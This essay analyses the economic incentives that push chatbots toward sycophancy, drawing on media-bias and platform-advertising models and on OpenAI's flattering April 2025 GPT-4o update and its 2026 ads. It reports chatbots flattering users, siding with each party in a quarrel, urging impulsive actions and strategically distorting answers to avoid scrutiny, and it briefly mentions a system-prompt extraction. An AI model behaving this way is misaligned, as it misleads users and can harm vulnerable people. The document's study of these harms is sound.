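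Unlike a newspaper, which prints one edition for everybody, a chatbot can write a different answer for each reader. Suppose views on Ruth and Daniel's dispute about the car are scored from −5 (Daniel is entirely in the right) to +5 (Ruth is entirely in the right). Ruth's view is +4, Daniel's is −4, and an impartial reading of the facts gives −1. Other people's views are spread evenly between Ruth's and Daniel's, and everyone dislikes slant as much as they like having their views confirmed.

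| | Ruth reads | Daniel reads |
|---|---|---|
| One newspaper for everybody | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two rival newspapers | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| A separate answer for each user | +1.5 | −2.5 |

The first two rows follow from Mullainathan and Shleifer's formulas. The third is an inference that applies their rule for an audience with a single belief to an audience of one. In that row, the chatbot agrees with each user's moral views, so it tells each sibling that they are in the right. The distance between the two answers is φ/(χ + φ) times the distance between the siblings' own views, and it does not depend on the facts of the case.

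This model has no advertisers. All the money comes from readers, so if they like having their views confirmed, subscriptions alone are enough to produce slant. A second chatbot that could also adapt to each user would offer Ruth the same slant at a lower price.

Mullainathan and Shleifer find that someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can recover all the facts, because each prints what the other omits. Ruth and Daniel could do the same by comparing the chatbot answers they received, but they would have to be willing to talk to each other.

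Chatbot companies might instead split the market as the rival newspapers do. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study companies that each pick one ready-made AI system and offer it to everyone. In one example with two equally large groups of users, one system scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, while another scores 0.85 and 0.80. The companies choose different systems, although the second is better on average. When a third system that suits both groups fairly well becomes available, both companies switch to it, and the average score across users falls from 0.85 to 0.84. The scores measure how well a system suits each group, which could reflect agreement, accuracy or anything else users like.

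### Readers who only want the truth

A media outlet can have reason to slant its reports toward its readers' beliefs even if no reader enjoys having those beliefs confirmed. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models an outlet that wants readers to think it is well informed. Readers can't observe its quality, so they judge it partly by whether its reports match what they already believe.

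For example, readers might think there is an 80% chance that a local factory is safe. They would then expect an outlet that is always right to say "safe" 80% of the time. An outlet that faithfully reports information that is right only 70% of the time would say "safe" 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the outlet was the perfect one would raise that to 56% after hearing "safe" and lower it to 34% after hearing "unsafe". The weaker outlet therefore has a reason to say "safe" even when its own information suggests the factory is unsafe.

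Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when readers later receive independent evidence, and they find that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce it. Mullainathan and Shleifer are more pessimistic about competition because they assume a different reason why people like being agreed with. If Ruth simply enjoys agreement, a rival has no reason to offer her anything else. If she takes it as a sign of a competent adviser, a rival or later evidence might correct her. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the agreeable chatbot as more competent, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Independent evidence about who deserved the car may never arrive, so Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, applied to family quarrels, would predict a lot of bias.

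### When advertisers pay for part of the news

*The Impact of Advertising on Media Bias* (Gal-Or, Geylani and Yildirim, 2012) adds advertisers to a model of a market in which readers want their views confirmed. Advertisers care about how many readers an outlet has and who those readers are. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Upset about political bias in the media*, companies whose products appeal to people of one political leaning will advertise in outlets with that leaning.

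Advertising can therefore increase slant or reduce it. If products appeal mostly to one side or the other, each advertiser wants an outlet whose readers are on the side that likes its product, and outlets gain by slanting further. If products appeal to nearly everyone, advertisers buy space in several outlets and mainly want large audiences, so an outlet gains by toning down its slant to attract readers from the other side. In a simplified version of the model, an outlet with slant s earns P(s)·N(s) from readers and A(s)·N(s) from advertisers, where N is the number of readers, P is the price and A is what advertisers pay per reader. Advertising raises slant if A·N increases with s, and lowers it if A·N decreases with s.

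Both effects seem weaker for a chatbot, though this is again an inference. A newspaper tones down its slant because readers on both sides see the same pages. A chatbot can take Ruth's side in one conversation and Daniel's in another, and still show both of them ads from the same carmaker. It also doesn't need to slant its answers to attract one political side, because the conversation already reveals a good deal about the user. Advertising would then leave the slant close to what users' own tastes had produced.

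### Advertising and users who trust it too much

Advertising can harm users without changing anyone's opinions about right and wrong. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that connects users with advertisers. The platform offers plans that mix entertaining content with ads. Users enjoy the content and learn about products from the ads, but some users, the naive ones, overestimate how informative the ads are.

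Both naive and sophisticated users are worse off when the platform earns its money from advertising rather than subscriptions. The platform shows naive users many ads, and they buy products that disappoint them. Sophisticated users are not misled by the ads, but they pay more because naive users' enthusiasm raises the price.

In an invented example, a product costs nothing to make, and buyers' true valuations are spread evenly from $0 to $100. If all buyers know their own valuations, the seller charges $50, the price p that maximizes p(100 − p). If ads then lead half of the buyers, the naive ones, to overvalue the product by $20, demand becomes proportional to 110 − p and the seller charges $55. A sophisticated buyer, whose valuation the ads don't change, pays $5 more for the same product, and a naive buyer whose true valuation is $40 pays $55.

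Offering both ad-supported and subscription plans makes matters worse, because the platform can then separate naive users from sophisticated ones. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that competition doesn't solve the problem either, because ads weaken competition between sellers and between platforms. A tax on digital ads can improve welfare.

The platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model has no opinions that it could adjust to suit users. One could speculate that a chatbot that sides with its users makes them less critical of the ads beside its answers, which would give an advertising-funded company an extra reason to agree with them. The model's results depend on users being naive about ads, but they don't connect that naivety to whether the platform agrees with users.

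### Whether to put an ad in the next answer

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot company that decides whether to include an ad in each answer to a user who isn't paying. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Ad-free answers add to the user's good experience with the chatbot, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Ads bring in money immediately but make the user more likely to leave. They may also lead the user to subscribe sooner, since some people pay to avoid ads.

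The best policy is a cutoff rule. The company should include an ad if

R × p ≥ β × (V_free − V_ad)

where R is the ad revenue if the user reads the answer and p is the chance that they do. V_free and V_ad are the user's expected future value to the company after an ad-free answer and after one with an ad, and β, which is less than one, discounts future money. Computing costs cancel out because both kinds of answer cost the same. If an ad would bring in 4 cents on average but reduce the user's discounted future value by 5 cents, the company should leave it out.

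Better rivals push the company toward ad-free answers. Fewer people read an answer with an ad in it, so the 4 cents might become 3. A good experience also matters more when users can easily leave, so the 5 cents might become 6. This second effect rests partly on an assumption about how the long-term advantage of ad-free answers changes as rivals improve. In a simulation with 500 users over 20 rounds, a company that always showed ads earned more early on but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. A company that never showed them had the most subscribers and the lowest early income. The best policy was to show ads some of the time.

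In the main version of the model, subscribers never cancel. This simplifies the mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues show in an appendix that their main arguments still hold if subscribers can cancel. But the assumption removes the main reason to please subscribers in the earlier worked example, which was to stop them from cancelling.

### Quality, ads and price together

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company with no rivals that designs a menu of plans, each with a quality, an ad load and a price. Users pick the plan they like best. Quality means capability, such as a better AI system, more computing effort per answer or a larger allowance of messages, and it costs money to supply. Ads reduce the benefit users get from quality, perhaps because users trust the answers less or hold back private details. But better answers make the ads more valuable, for instance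 by helping the company match ads to what the user wants.

A user who values quality at θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets a benefit of

θ × q × (1 − δa) − T

from a plan with quality q, ad load a and price T. The ad load runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys. For a given ad load, the company supplies

q = (2θ − 1)(1 − δa) + λa

or nothing if this is negative, where λ is the extra ad revenue from better quality. The formula contains 2θ − 1 rather than θ because a good cheap plan tempts users away from expensive ones. Without advertising, that loss outweighs what the company could charge the less keen half of its users, so it offers them nothing.

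In one of Ji and colleagues' illustrations, adding advertising helps some users and hurts others. The illustration assumes that a full load of ads destroys 60% of the quality (δ = 0.6) and that λ is 0.2. The least keen quarter of users still get no useful service. The next 42% get a plan with full advertising and are better off than under subscriptions alone. The remaining third are worse off, including the top 15%, who see no ads. Their service is unchanged, but the company can charge them more for it because the plans just below theirs have become worse.

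The same formula explains why limiting ads can lower quality. In that illustration, with no limit, the company shows a user with θ = 0.4 a full load of ads and supplies a quality of 0.12. If a regulator caps the ad load at 0.8, quality falls to 0.056, and at a cap of 0.5 it falls to zero. Quality falls because ad revenue no longer covers the cost of serving this user well, including the subscriptions lost when others switch to the cheaper plan.

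A cap on advertising can still help users overall if ads do enough damage. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and a modest basic return from showing ads, total consumer benefit is 0.032 without a cap, 0.042 under a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the full ad load. But if unlimited advertising still leaves some people without a useful service, as when δ is 0.6, even a slight cap reduces total consumer benefit.

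### From ads and quality to agreement

| Model | Where the company's reward comes from | What the company chooses | Can it choose to agree with users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullainathan and Shleifer | Readers | Slant and price | Yes |
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | Reputation with readers | What to report | Yes |
| Gal-Or and colleagues | Readers and advertisers | Slant and prices | Yes |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Subscribers or advertisers | Plans with content and ads | No |
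| Wei and colleagues | Share of users, weighted by score | Which AI system to offer | Not separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Advertisers, later subscribers | Whether to show an ad | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Subscribers and advertisers | Quality, ad load and price | No |
| Cheng and Reshidi | Users' continued trust | How far to distort an answer | Yes |

The two models that deal most directly with how chatbots make money therefore predict nothing about moral agreement. A prediction would require an added assumption about how agreement affects users, and would depend mostly on that assumption.

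Suppose people were more likely to read an answer and come back when the chatbot agreed with them. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a more agreeable answer would then make the user more likely to stay, and if it carried an ad, it would also bring in more money immediately. The company would therefore have a reason to make its chatbot agreeable whether it relied on ads or hoped to sell subscriptions. The model makes the simplifying assumption that subscribers never cancel, and the prediction for subscribers depends heavily on it, because the company would then have a commercial reason to flatter free users only until they paid.

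Agreement shouldn't be treated as another kind of quality in Ji and colleagues' model, because quality takes computing power, while telling a user that she is right takes no more than telling her that she is wrong. If users valued agreement as they value quality, the company might give everyone as much as they liked, since providing it is nearly free, or it might limit agreement on the cheaper plans to make the expensive ones more attractive.

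The effect of an ad cap on agreement is just as uncertain. A cap would make each free user less valuable to the company, which would weaken its reason to flatter them. But it would also make quality harder to pay for, so the company might rely more on flattery, which costs less.

### A company that wants to look reliable

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, the company wants only to seem as reliable as it claims to be, because a user who becomes convinced that it is less reliable will leave. This incentive applies to any company that gains from keeping its users, whether subscribers or advertisers pay it. Agreement itself earns no reward in the model, and users don't enjoy it.

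A company might advertise a chatbot that excels at mathematics, and a user might then ask it about taxes. The company knows whether the chatbot is equally good at tax, but the user doesn't. Before any question arrives, the company sets a policy for turning the chatbot's honest assessment into an answer. The user knows this policy and, after receiving an answer, may check it, which reveals the truth.

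Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior view than the chatbot's honest assessment is, and exaggerated if it is further away. In their model, a company that wants its weak chatbot to pass for a strong one should exaggerate, because a well-informed adviser has good grounds to depart further from what the user expected. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the weaker outlet chooses sycophancy to protect its reputation. The predictions differ because the outlet picks one of two options, while the chatbot gives an estimate.

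The company chooses answers to minimize a loss with three parts:

loss = D(Q, H) + D₀ × E[c(r)] + E[c(r) × (r − t)²] / 2v

Here t is how far the honest assessment is from the user's view, r is how far the answer is from the user's view, c(r) is the chance that the user checks an answer that far from their view, and E is the average over all assessments.

The first part, D(Q, H), measures how much the chatbot's usual spread of answers, Q, differs from the spread the advertised chatbot would give, H. This difference pushes the company to exaggerate. The second part is the damage from being checked even when the answer is honest, because a weak chatbot's honest answers tend to be further from the truth than the advertised chatbot's. D₀ is the average of this damage per check. The third part is the damage from a check that exposes distortion, which rises with the square of the distortion. A given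 distortion does more damage when the advertised chatbot is more precise, meaning that v, the uncertainty left in its answers, is smaller.

If users check every answer with the same probability, the second part is fixed and the company always exaggerates. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chatbot moves 30% of the way from the user's view toward its own evidence, while the advertised one would move 97% of the way. With no checking, the best policy multiplies every departure from the user's view by about 1.80. The factor is 1.19 if users check a quarter of the answers, and still 1.06 if they check all of them.

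The result changes if people accept answers they expected and check those that surprise them. Moving an answer slightly toward the user's view then avoids some checks, and the penalty is tiny because it depends on the square of the shift. In the extreme case where the advertised chatbot is nearly perfect, the company minimizes c(r) × (w + (r − t)²), where w is the weak chatbot's remaining uncertainty.

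For example, suppose the honest assessment is one unit from the user's view, w is 0.7, and the chance of a check is 10% plus 10 percentage points for each unit of surprise. An honest answer gives 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.140. An answer 0.8 units from the user's view gives 0.18 × (0.7 + 0.04) = 0.133, which is lower, so the company prefers it.

In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chance of a check rises from zero for unsurprising answers to about a quarter for surprising ones. The best policy is then to be sycophantic for about 85% of the chatbot's assessments and to exaggerate the rest. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy. The sycophancy fades if the chatbot becomes nearly as good as advertised, or if it is so poor that its honest answers hardly differ from the user's view.

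It isn't obvious that people should check surprising answers more. If they only want an accurate estimate, a surprising answer needs less checking because it is more likely to come from the good chatbot. Checking surprising answers more makes sense when more is at stake, as it is for an employee who gets blamed only if the chatbot's advice leads them to depart from the usual practice.

### Checking a moral answer

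In Cheng and Reshidi's model, two of the three parts of the loss depend on a check that reveals the truth. Ruth can't look up whether she was entitled to the car the way she could look up a tax rule. If moral questions have no true answer, or nobody can observe it, the result does not formally apply to such questions.

Suppose Ruth never checks moral answers because there is nothing to check them against. Her rate of checking is then constant at zero, and a constant rate leads to exaggeration. The company's concern for its reputation would lead the chatbot to present mild doubts about her conduct as strong ones, making it less agreeable.

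More realistically, Ruth accepts a welcome verdict and takes an unwelcome one to a friend or another chatbot. Cheng and Reshidi point out that an imperfect check gives weaker evidence about a chatbot but still gives a weak chatbot a reason to avoid scrutiny. But their imperfect check is a noisy measure of the truth, whereas Ruth's friend has heard only her version and will probably side with her. The check would then count against a chatbot that disagreed with her, even if the chatbot was right. That would directly reward agreement, an incentive Cheng and Reshidi deliberately left out. They cite earlier research that found more sycophancy on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer, but that pattern has several other possible explanations.

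The model also assumes that each user's view is a sound summary of what is known before the chatbot looks at the evidence. This can't be true of both Ruth and Daniel, because two opposite views can't both be sound summaries of the same background facts. On the earlier scale, with Ruth at +4, Daniel at −4 and the evidence at −1, a chatbot that moves 30% of the way from the user's view to the evidence would give Ruth an answer of +2.5 and Daniel an answer of −3.1. Cheng and Reshidi's definition counts both answers as honest, although each sibling is told that they are in the right.

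The argument applies best to the factual parts of a quarrel. If Ruth asks a chatbot whether her mother's will left the car to both children, she can check the answer by reading the will, and she is more likely to do so if it isn't the answer she wanted.

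## ChatGPT before advertising: the agreeable update of April 2025

When OpenAI decided to release an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, its teams had different evidence and disagreed, and the company went with the usage figures. The economic models leave out this kind of disagreement because they treat a chatbot company as a single decision-maker that works out which answers earn the most.

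ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025. OpenAI earned its money from subscribers and businesses, and most users paid nothing. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By August it had 700 million, of whom about 20 million, or 3%, subscribed. The April update is therefore a useful test of whether a company without advertisers still has a reason to flatter its users.

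### Counting return visits

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives the most detailed account. OpenAI began as a research lab that judged its work by whether new demonstrations impressed people. In early 2023 it hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial and that some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

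OpenAI also updated ChatGPT often. Its post-mortem on the April update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports five major updates to the chatbot's personality and helpfulness in the year after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. Each update combined many smaller training changes that engineers had tested separately.

### The version called HH

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

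Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It seemed too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described a weaker warning in its post-mortem. According to that account, some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal tests. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific objection about sycophancy and not just a vague unease.

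OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers weighed good A/B test results against a few people's impressions and went with the test results. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day.

Users started complaining right away. ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses, and when someone asked as a joke about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to tone down the flattery by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began to withdraw HH, which took about a day.

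The original system prompt may have been part of the problem. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and according to Fortune (2025), the text included an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The instruction doesn't mention users' moral views, but a chatbot that matches Ruth's anger at Daniel will sound awkward if its next sentence suggests that she should have called him.

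### How ratings can outweigh everything else

OpenAI's explanation is mostly about training, which combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

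For example, suppose the primary signal scores a balanced answer to Ruth slightly higher than a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering one much higher.

| Answer to Ruth | Primary score | Ratings score | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She earned some recognition but should have called Daniel | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| She had every right to the car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

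The flattering answer scores higher overall once the ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though the individual scores for each answer stay the same. Adding a new signal reduces the weight of the old ones, which had kept the model's answers honest.

The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Memory might matter in a family quarrel, because a chatbot that remembers six months of a user's complaints about her brother has more material to draw on when it agrees with her.

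User ratings also influenced the decision to release HH. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. Because the tests partly measured approval, which HH had learned to win, its good results were weaker evidence of quality than they must have seemed.

### Why people came back to HH

The published evidence doesn't establish that flattery brought people back. The engineers had also been trying to improve GPT-4o's science, coding, intuition and memory, and any of those improvements might have brought people back. OpenAI's post-mortem explains why HH flattered people, but not why they returned. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked extra agreement slightly less and a better model noticeably more, so it is plausible that people returned because the model had improved.

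The size of the increase isn't public either. OpenAI may have to give the relevant records to investigators. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed it about sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

OpenAI also withdrew HH too soon for anyone to learn how it affected subscriptions. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said that a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users hadn't noticed it. If so, the company probably acted out of embarrassment, before any loss of customers could have forced it to. It might have kept a subtler version that flattered people just as effectively.

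To some extent, an agreeable model survived when OpenAI replaced HH with GG, its version from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already posted that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in math, science and coding, so GG again became the default. An agreeable model can thus survive because it comes with other improvements that everybody wants.

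ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users at the end of March to about 700 million in early August, according to a statement by Turley that Willison (2025) quotes. Turley attributed the past year's growth about equally to better models (including their personality), new features such as search, and easier access, such as use without logging in. An agreeable default didn't stop ChatGPT from growing, but these figures can't show whether it helped.

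The harms took longer to appear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. An A/B test before a release records who comes back over the next few days or weeks, so it can't include the cost of a lawsuit filed months later.

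### A colder ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most plans at the same time. Some people were distraught, calling the new model cold and saying they had lost a friend. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers.

Demand from paying customers only partly explains why OpenAI restored a flattering product. In an interview that month with Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Turley said that usage and growth looked great after GPT-5 launched and that keeping an old model running cost money. He justified the decision by the need to serve power users as well as average ones. The figures had also been good for HH in April, but vocal users hated it. OpenAI gave way to vocal users both times, although they wanted a less flattering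 model in April and the return of a flattering one in August.

Those users may account for a disproportionate share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Turley admitted underestimating how many power users were on plans cheaper than the $200 one. If most of the attached users subscribed, they would make up around 5% of ChatGPT's 20 million subscribers, but there is no public figure for how many do.

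Warmth is also different from agreement. A curt friend can still tell Ruth that she was right. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, when the models took a side, GPT-5 endorsed people asking for advice as often as GPT-4o did. Users who found GPT-5 cold may have missed GPT-4o's manner more than its agreement.

OpenAI said it took the preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Fortune (2026) reported as the company prepared to retire GPT-4o permanently. Users of the newer models can choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, so people who want a warmer tone can have it without OpenAI giving it to everyone. If the friendlier settings also make the chatbot agree more, users who want more agreement could get it by choosing them.

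### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, which included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the announcement to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

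The reported memo linked a less validating model to a failure to connect with users and set a target for daily use. It contained no instruction to make ChatGPT more agreeable, and a team could have reached the target by making the chatbot faster. Still, an employee who wanted to make the model blunter would have had a hard time that autumn.

Altman followed with a "code red" in early December. He told employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve the chatbot, according to *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025). Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that Altman asked in the memo for better personalization, speed and reliability, and for the ability to handle a wider range of questions. Brad Lightcap, then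 the chief operating officer, defended the alert as a normal way for a company "doing a bazillion things" to concentrate.

According to a later Wall Street Journal report, Altman wanted to improve the model by making "better use of user signals". He also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Tangermann, who relays the report in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, warns that relying on user feedback could make ChatGPT more sycophantic.

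The warning is Tangermann's own, but the concern is reasonable, because the April problem came from a badly weighted user signal. But "user signals" is a broad term that could include whether people have to ask the same question again, which is a better measure of usefulness than a thumbs-up. By December, OpenAI was also measuring sycophancy before every release, so a new HH would have had to pass a test that OpenAI had not run on the old one.

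OpenAI took these steps while postponing advertising, which suggests that competition for users was enough to make it want a more appealing chatbot. But the company already had advertising plans and started testing ads within months, so in December it may have valued daily users partly for the ads they would later see.

### Turley's argument about incentives

On a podcast produced by OpenAI (2025) in July 2025, Turley argued that incentives predict outcomes and that ChatGPT's revenue model gives OpenAI the right incentives. The host had pointed out that social media companies earn more when people stay longer. Turley replied that people use ChatGPT to get things done, such as writing an email they have been dreading, and that a better product helps them finish faster. He said OpenAI therefore does not optimize for time spent. It does care about long-term retention, he said, because someone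 who returns three months later must have found the product valuable.

In the August interview with Heath, he extended this to personal advice, saying that "in no case is our incentive not to give good life advice". He said the business was simple because the product is free and people who like it subscribe.

He is right about time, since longer conversations only add to OpenAI's costs under a flat subscription. But a company with no reason to prolong conversations may still have a reason to flatter users, because flattery can be quick. Telling Ruth that she had every right to the car takes one sentence, while helping her see Daniel's side might take half an hour. If she leaves satisfied and comes back next week, the flattering answer has saved her time and improved retention, so it would look like a success by both of Turley's standards.

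Turley's test of value also takes three months, which is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's updates in the year before HH. A company that releases a new version every ten weeks can't wait that long to judge each one, so it has to rely on quicker measures, such as ratings and whether users return daily. After the rollback, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Giving it more weight is difficult because, according to Rachitsky in *Inside ChatGPT*, some users leave ChatGPT and come back months later to use it more than before.

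The company has another reason to want free users to return. Turley described them to Heath as "a funnel" toward paid plans, and people who have stopped using ChatGPT are unlikely to subscribe. In the earlier example, a subscriber was worth $340 and each message cost $0.01, so a free user who sends 100 messages a month costs the company $1. If one in 200 such users subscribes each month, the chance of a subscription is worth $1.70 per user, and the company gains by keeping them even though it shows them no ads. If only one in 400 subscribes, that chance is worth 85 cents and the company loses money on them.

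OpenAI may still want them, because a large, growing audience helps its case with investors. The company was worth $500 billion in late 2025 and needed billions more for chips and data centers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber defections remained a challenge. Those defections give the company a strong reason to find out what keeps subscribers.

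In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5's release, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for. It says it also tracks whether they come back each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times the same thing.

This is a good reply for practical tasks, where people can see whether an answer worked. It works less well for advice about a quarrel, because Ruth might return to a chatbot that helps her make peace with Daniel or to one that helps her stay angry. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed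 them, but frequent use is still poor evidence that a chatbot is doing someone good.

### Flattery and moral questions

Most of the answers that people mocked in April were praise. A chatbot that praises a plan for a soggy cereal cafe misleads the would-be owner, but it doesn't side with them against anyone else. OpenAI also described behavior closer to moral matters, writing in its post-mortem that HH aimed to please by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In the interview with Rachitsky, Turley gave the example of a chatbot that tells a user, "You're totally right. You should break up with your boyfriend".

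HH might have supported the boyfriend just as warmly, but there seems to be no published test that gave it both sides of a quarrel. One would expect a model that had learned from each person's ratings of their own conversations to agree with each user's moral views, but for HH this remains an inference.

It is also unclear whether moral advice had anything to do with HH's success in the A/B test. OpenAI wrote that deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus and that people had sought it much less a year earlier. If such conversations were a small part of the total, the test results mostly reflected emails, homework and code. A model could learn from ratings of those tasks that users like agreement, and then also agree with users about their family quarrels. OpenAI would then have a chatbot that sides with Ruth and with Daniel even if siding with them never earned the company anything.

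OpenAI has since tried to deal with moral advice directly. Its August 2025 statement says that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. This would keep ChatGPT from giving opposite verdicts, but its questions could still favor one side. Asking Ruth how three years of unpaid care affected her will lead her to a different conclusion than asking her what Daniel was expecting.

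Rachitsky described a happier case to Turley, in which he and his wife disagreed about whether it was safe to microwave a dish, eat part of it and put the rest back in the fridge, and asked ChatGPT as a neutral third party. Turley replied that it mattered whether the chatbot had decided the question for them or helped them settle it themselves. It probably mattered at least as much that they asked together. Because they read the same answer, ChatGPT couldn't tell each of them privately that they were right, as it could with Ruth and Daniel, who asked separately and never compared answers.

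OpenAI offered personalization as part of the remedy for HH, but it could also make ChatGPT more agreeable. In its first statement on the rollback, the company said that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million people and promised users more control. On the podcast, Chen and Turley said that ChatGPT should be neutral by default but let people bring their own values to it, within limits. Someone who asks for a conservative or liberal view of a question knows what they are getting, but someone who picks a friendly personality has asked for a tone and may not realize it if the chatbot also becomes readier to take their side.

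The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, sets roughly the right limit on how agreeable a chatbot should be. It allows the chatbot to adapt to users but prohibits flattery on both objective and subjective questions, as Fortune reported during the rollback. That rule was already in force when OpenAI released HH, but none of the tests that could have blocked the release checked whether the model followed it.

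## Advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026

ChatGPT began showing ads on February 9, 2026, less than ten months after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the chatbot overly agreeable. OpenAI released that update before it had any advertisers, so the question is whether advertising adds to the incentive to flatter users. The company has explained in some detail who sees the ads, how it picks them and what it charges, but it has said much less about whether ChatGPT's answers have changed since the ads appeared.

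### From "last resort" to launch

In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" as a business model. In January 2026 he confirmed that ads were coming, and Storyboard18 reported that he cited the cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who would rather not pay. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI begins testing ads inside ChatGPT* put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at more than $1.4 trillion, about 70 times its annualized revenue at the time.

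OpenAI published five principles with the January announcement. It said that advertising would support its mission by making AI more accessible. Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and advertisers would not see conversations. Users could turn off personalization or pay for a plan without ads. The fifth principle, headed "Long-term value", included the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

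When the test began in February, OpenAI said it was putting these principles into practice and went through them again. But under "Long-term value", it now described how ads can help people who are comparing options, and it left out the pledge about time spent. It also left that pledge out of a closing list of what "will always remain true". The omission may mean nothing, since OpenAI still refers to its ad principles in later posts and doesn't appear to have withdrawn any of them. But the company has repeated this pledge less than the others, though it bears most directly on flattery.

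John Battelle, who has written about the technology business for decades, thought the first ads looked harmless. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he compared them to Google's ads 25 years earlier and Facebook's in 2012, which also started out simple. But he noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models", which he considered a very large loophole.

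### A small but growing share of revenue

The annualized run rate of ChatGPT's ads rose from $1 billion at the end of August to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Over 100,000 advertisers were using the platform by October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The ads now run in more than 80 countries.

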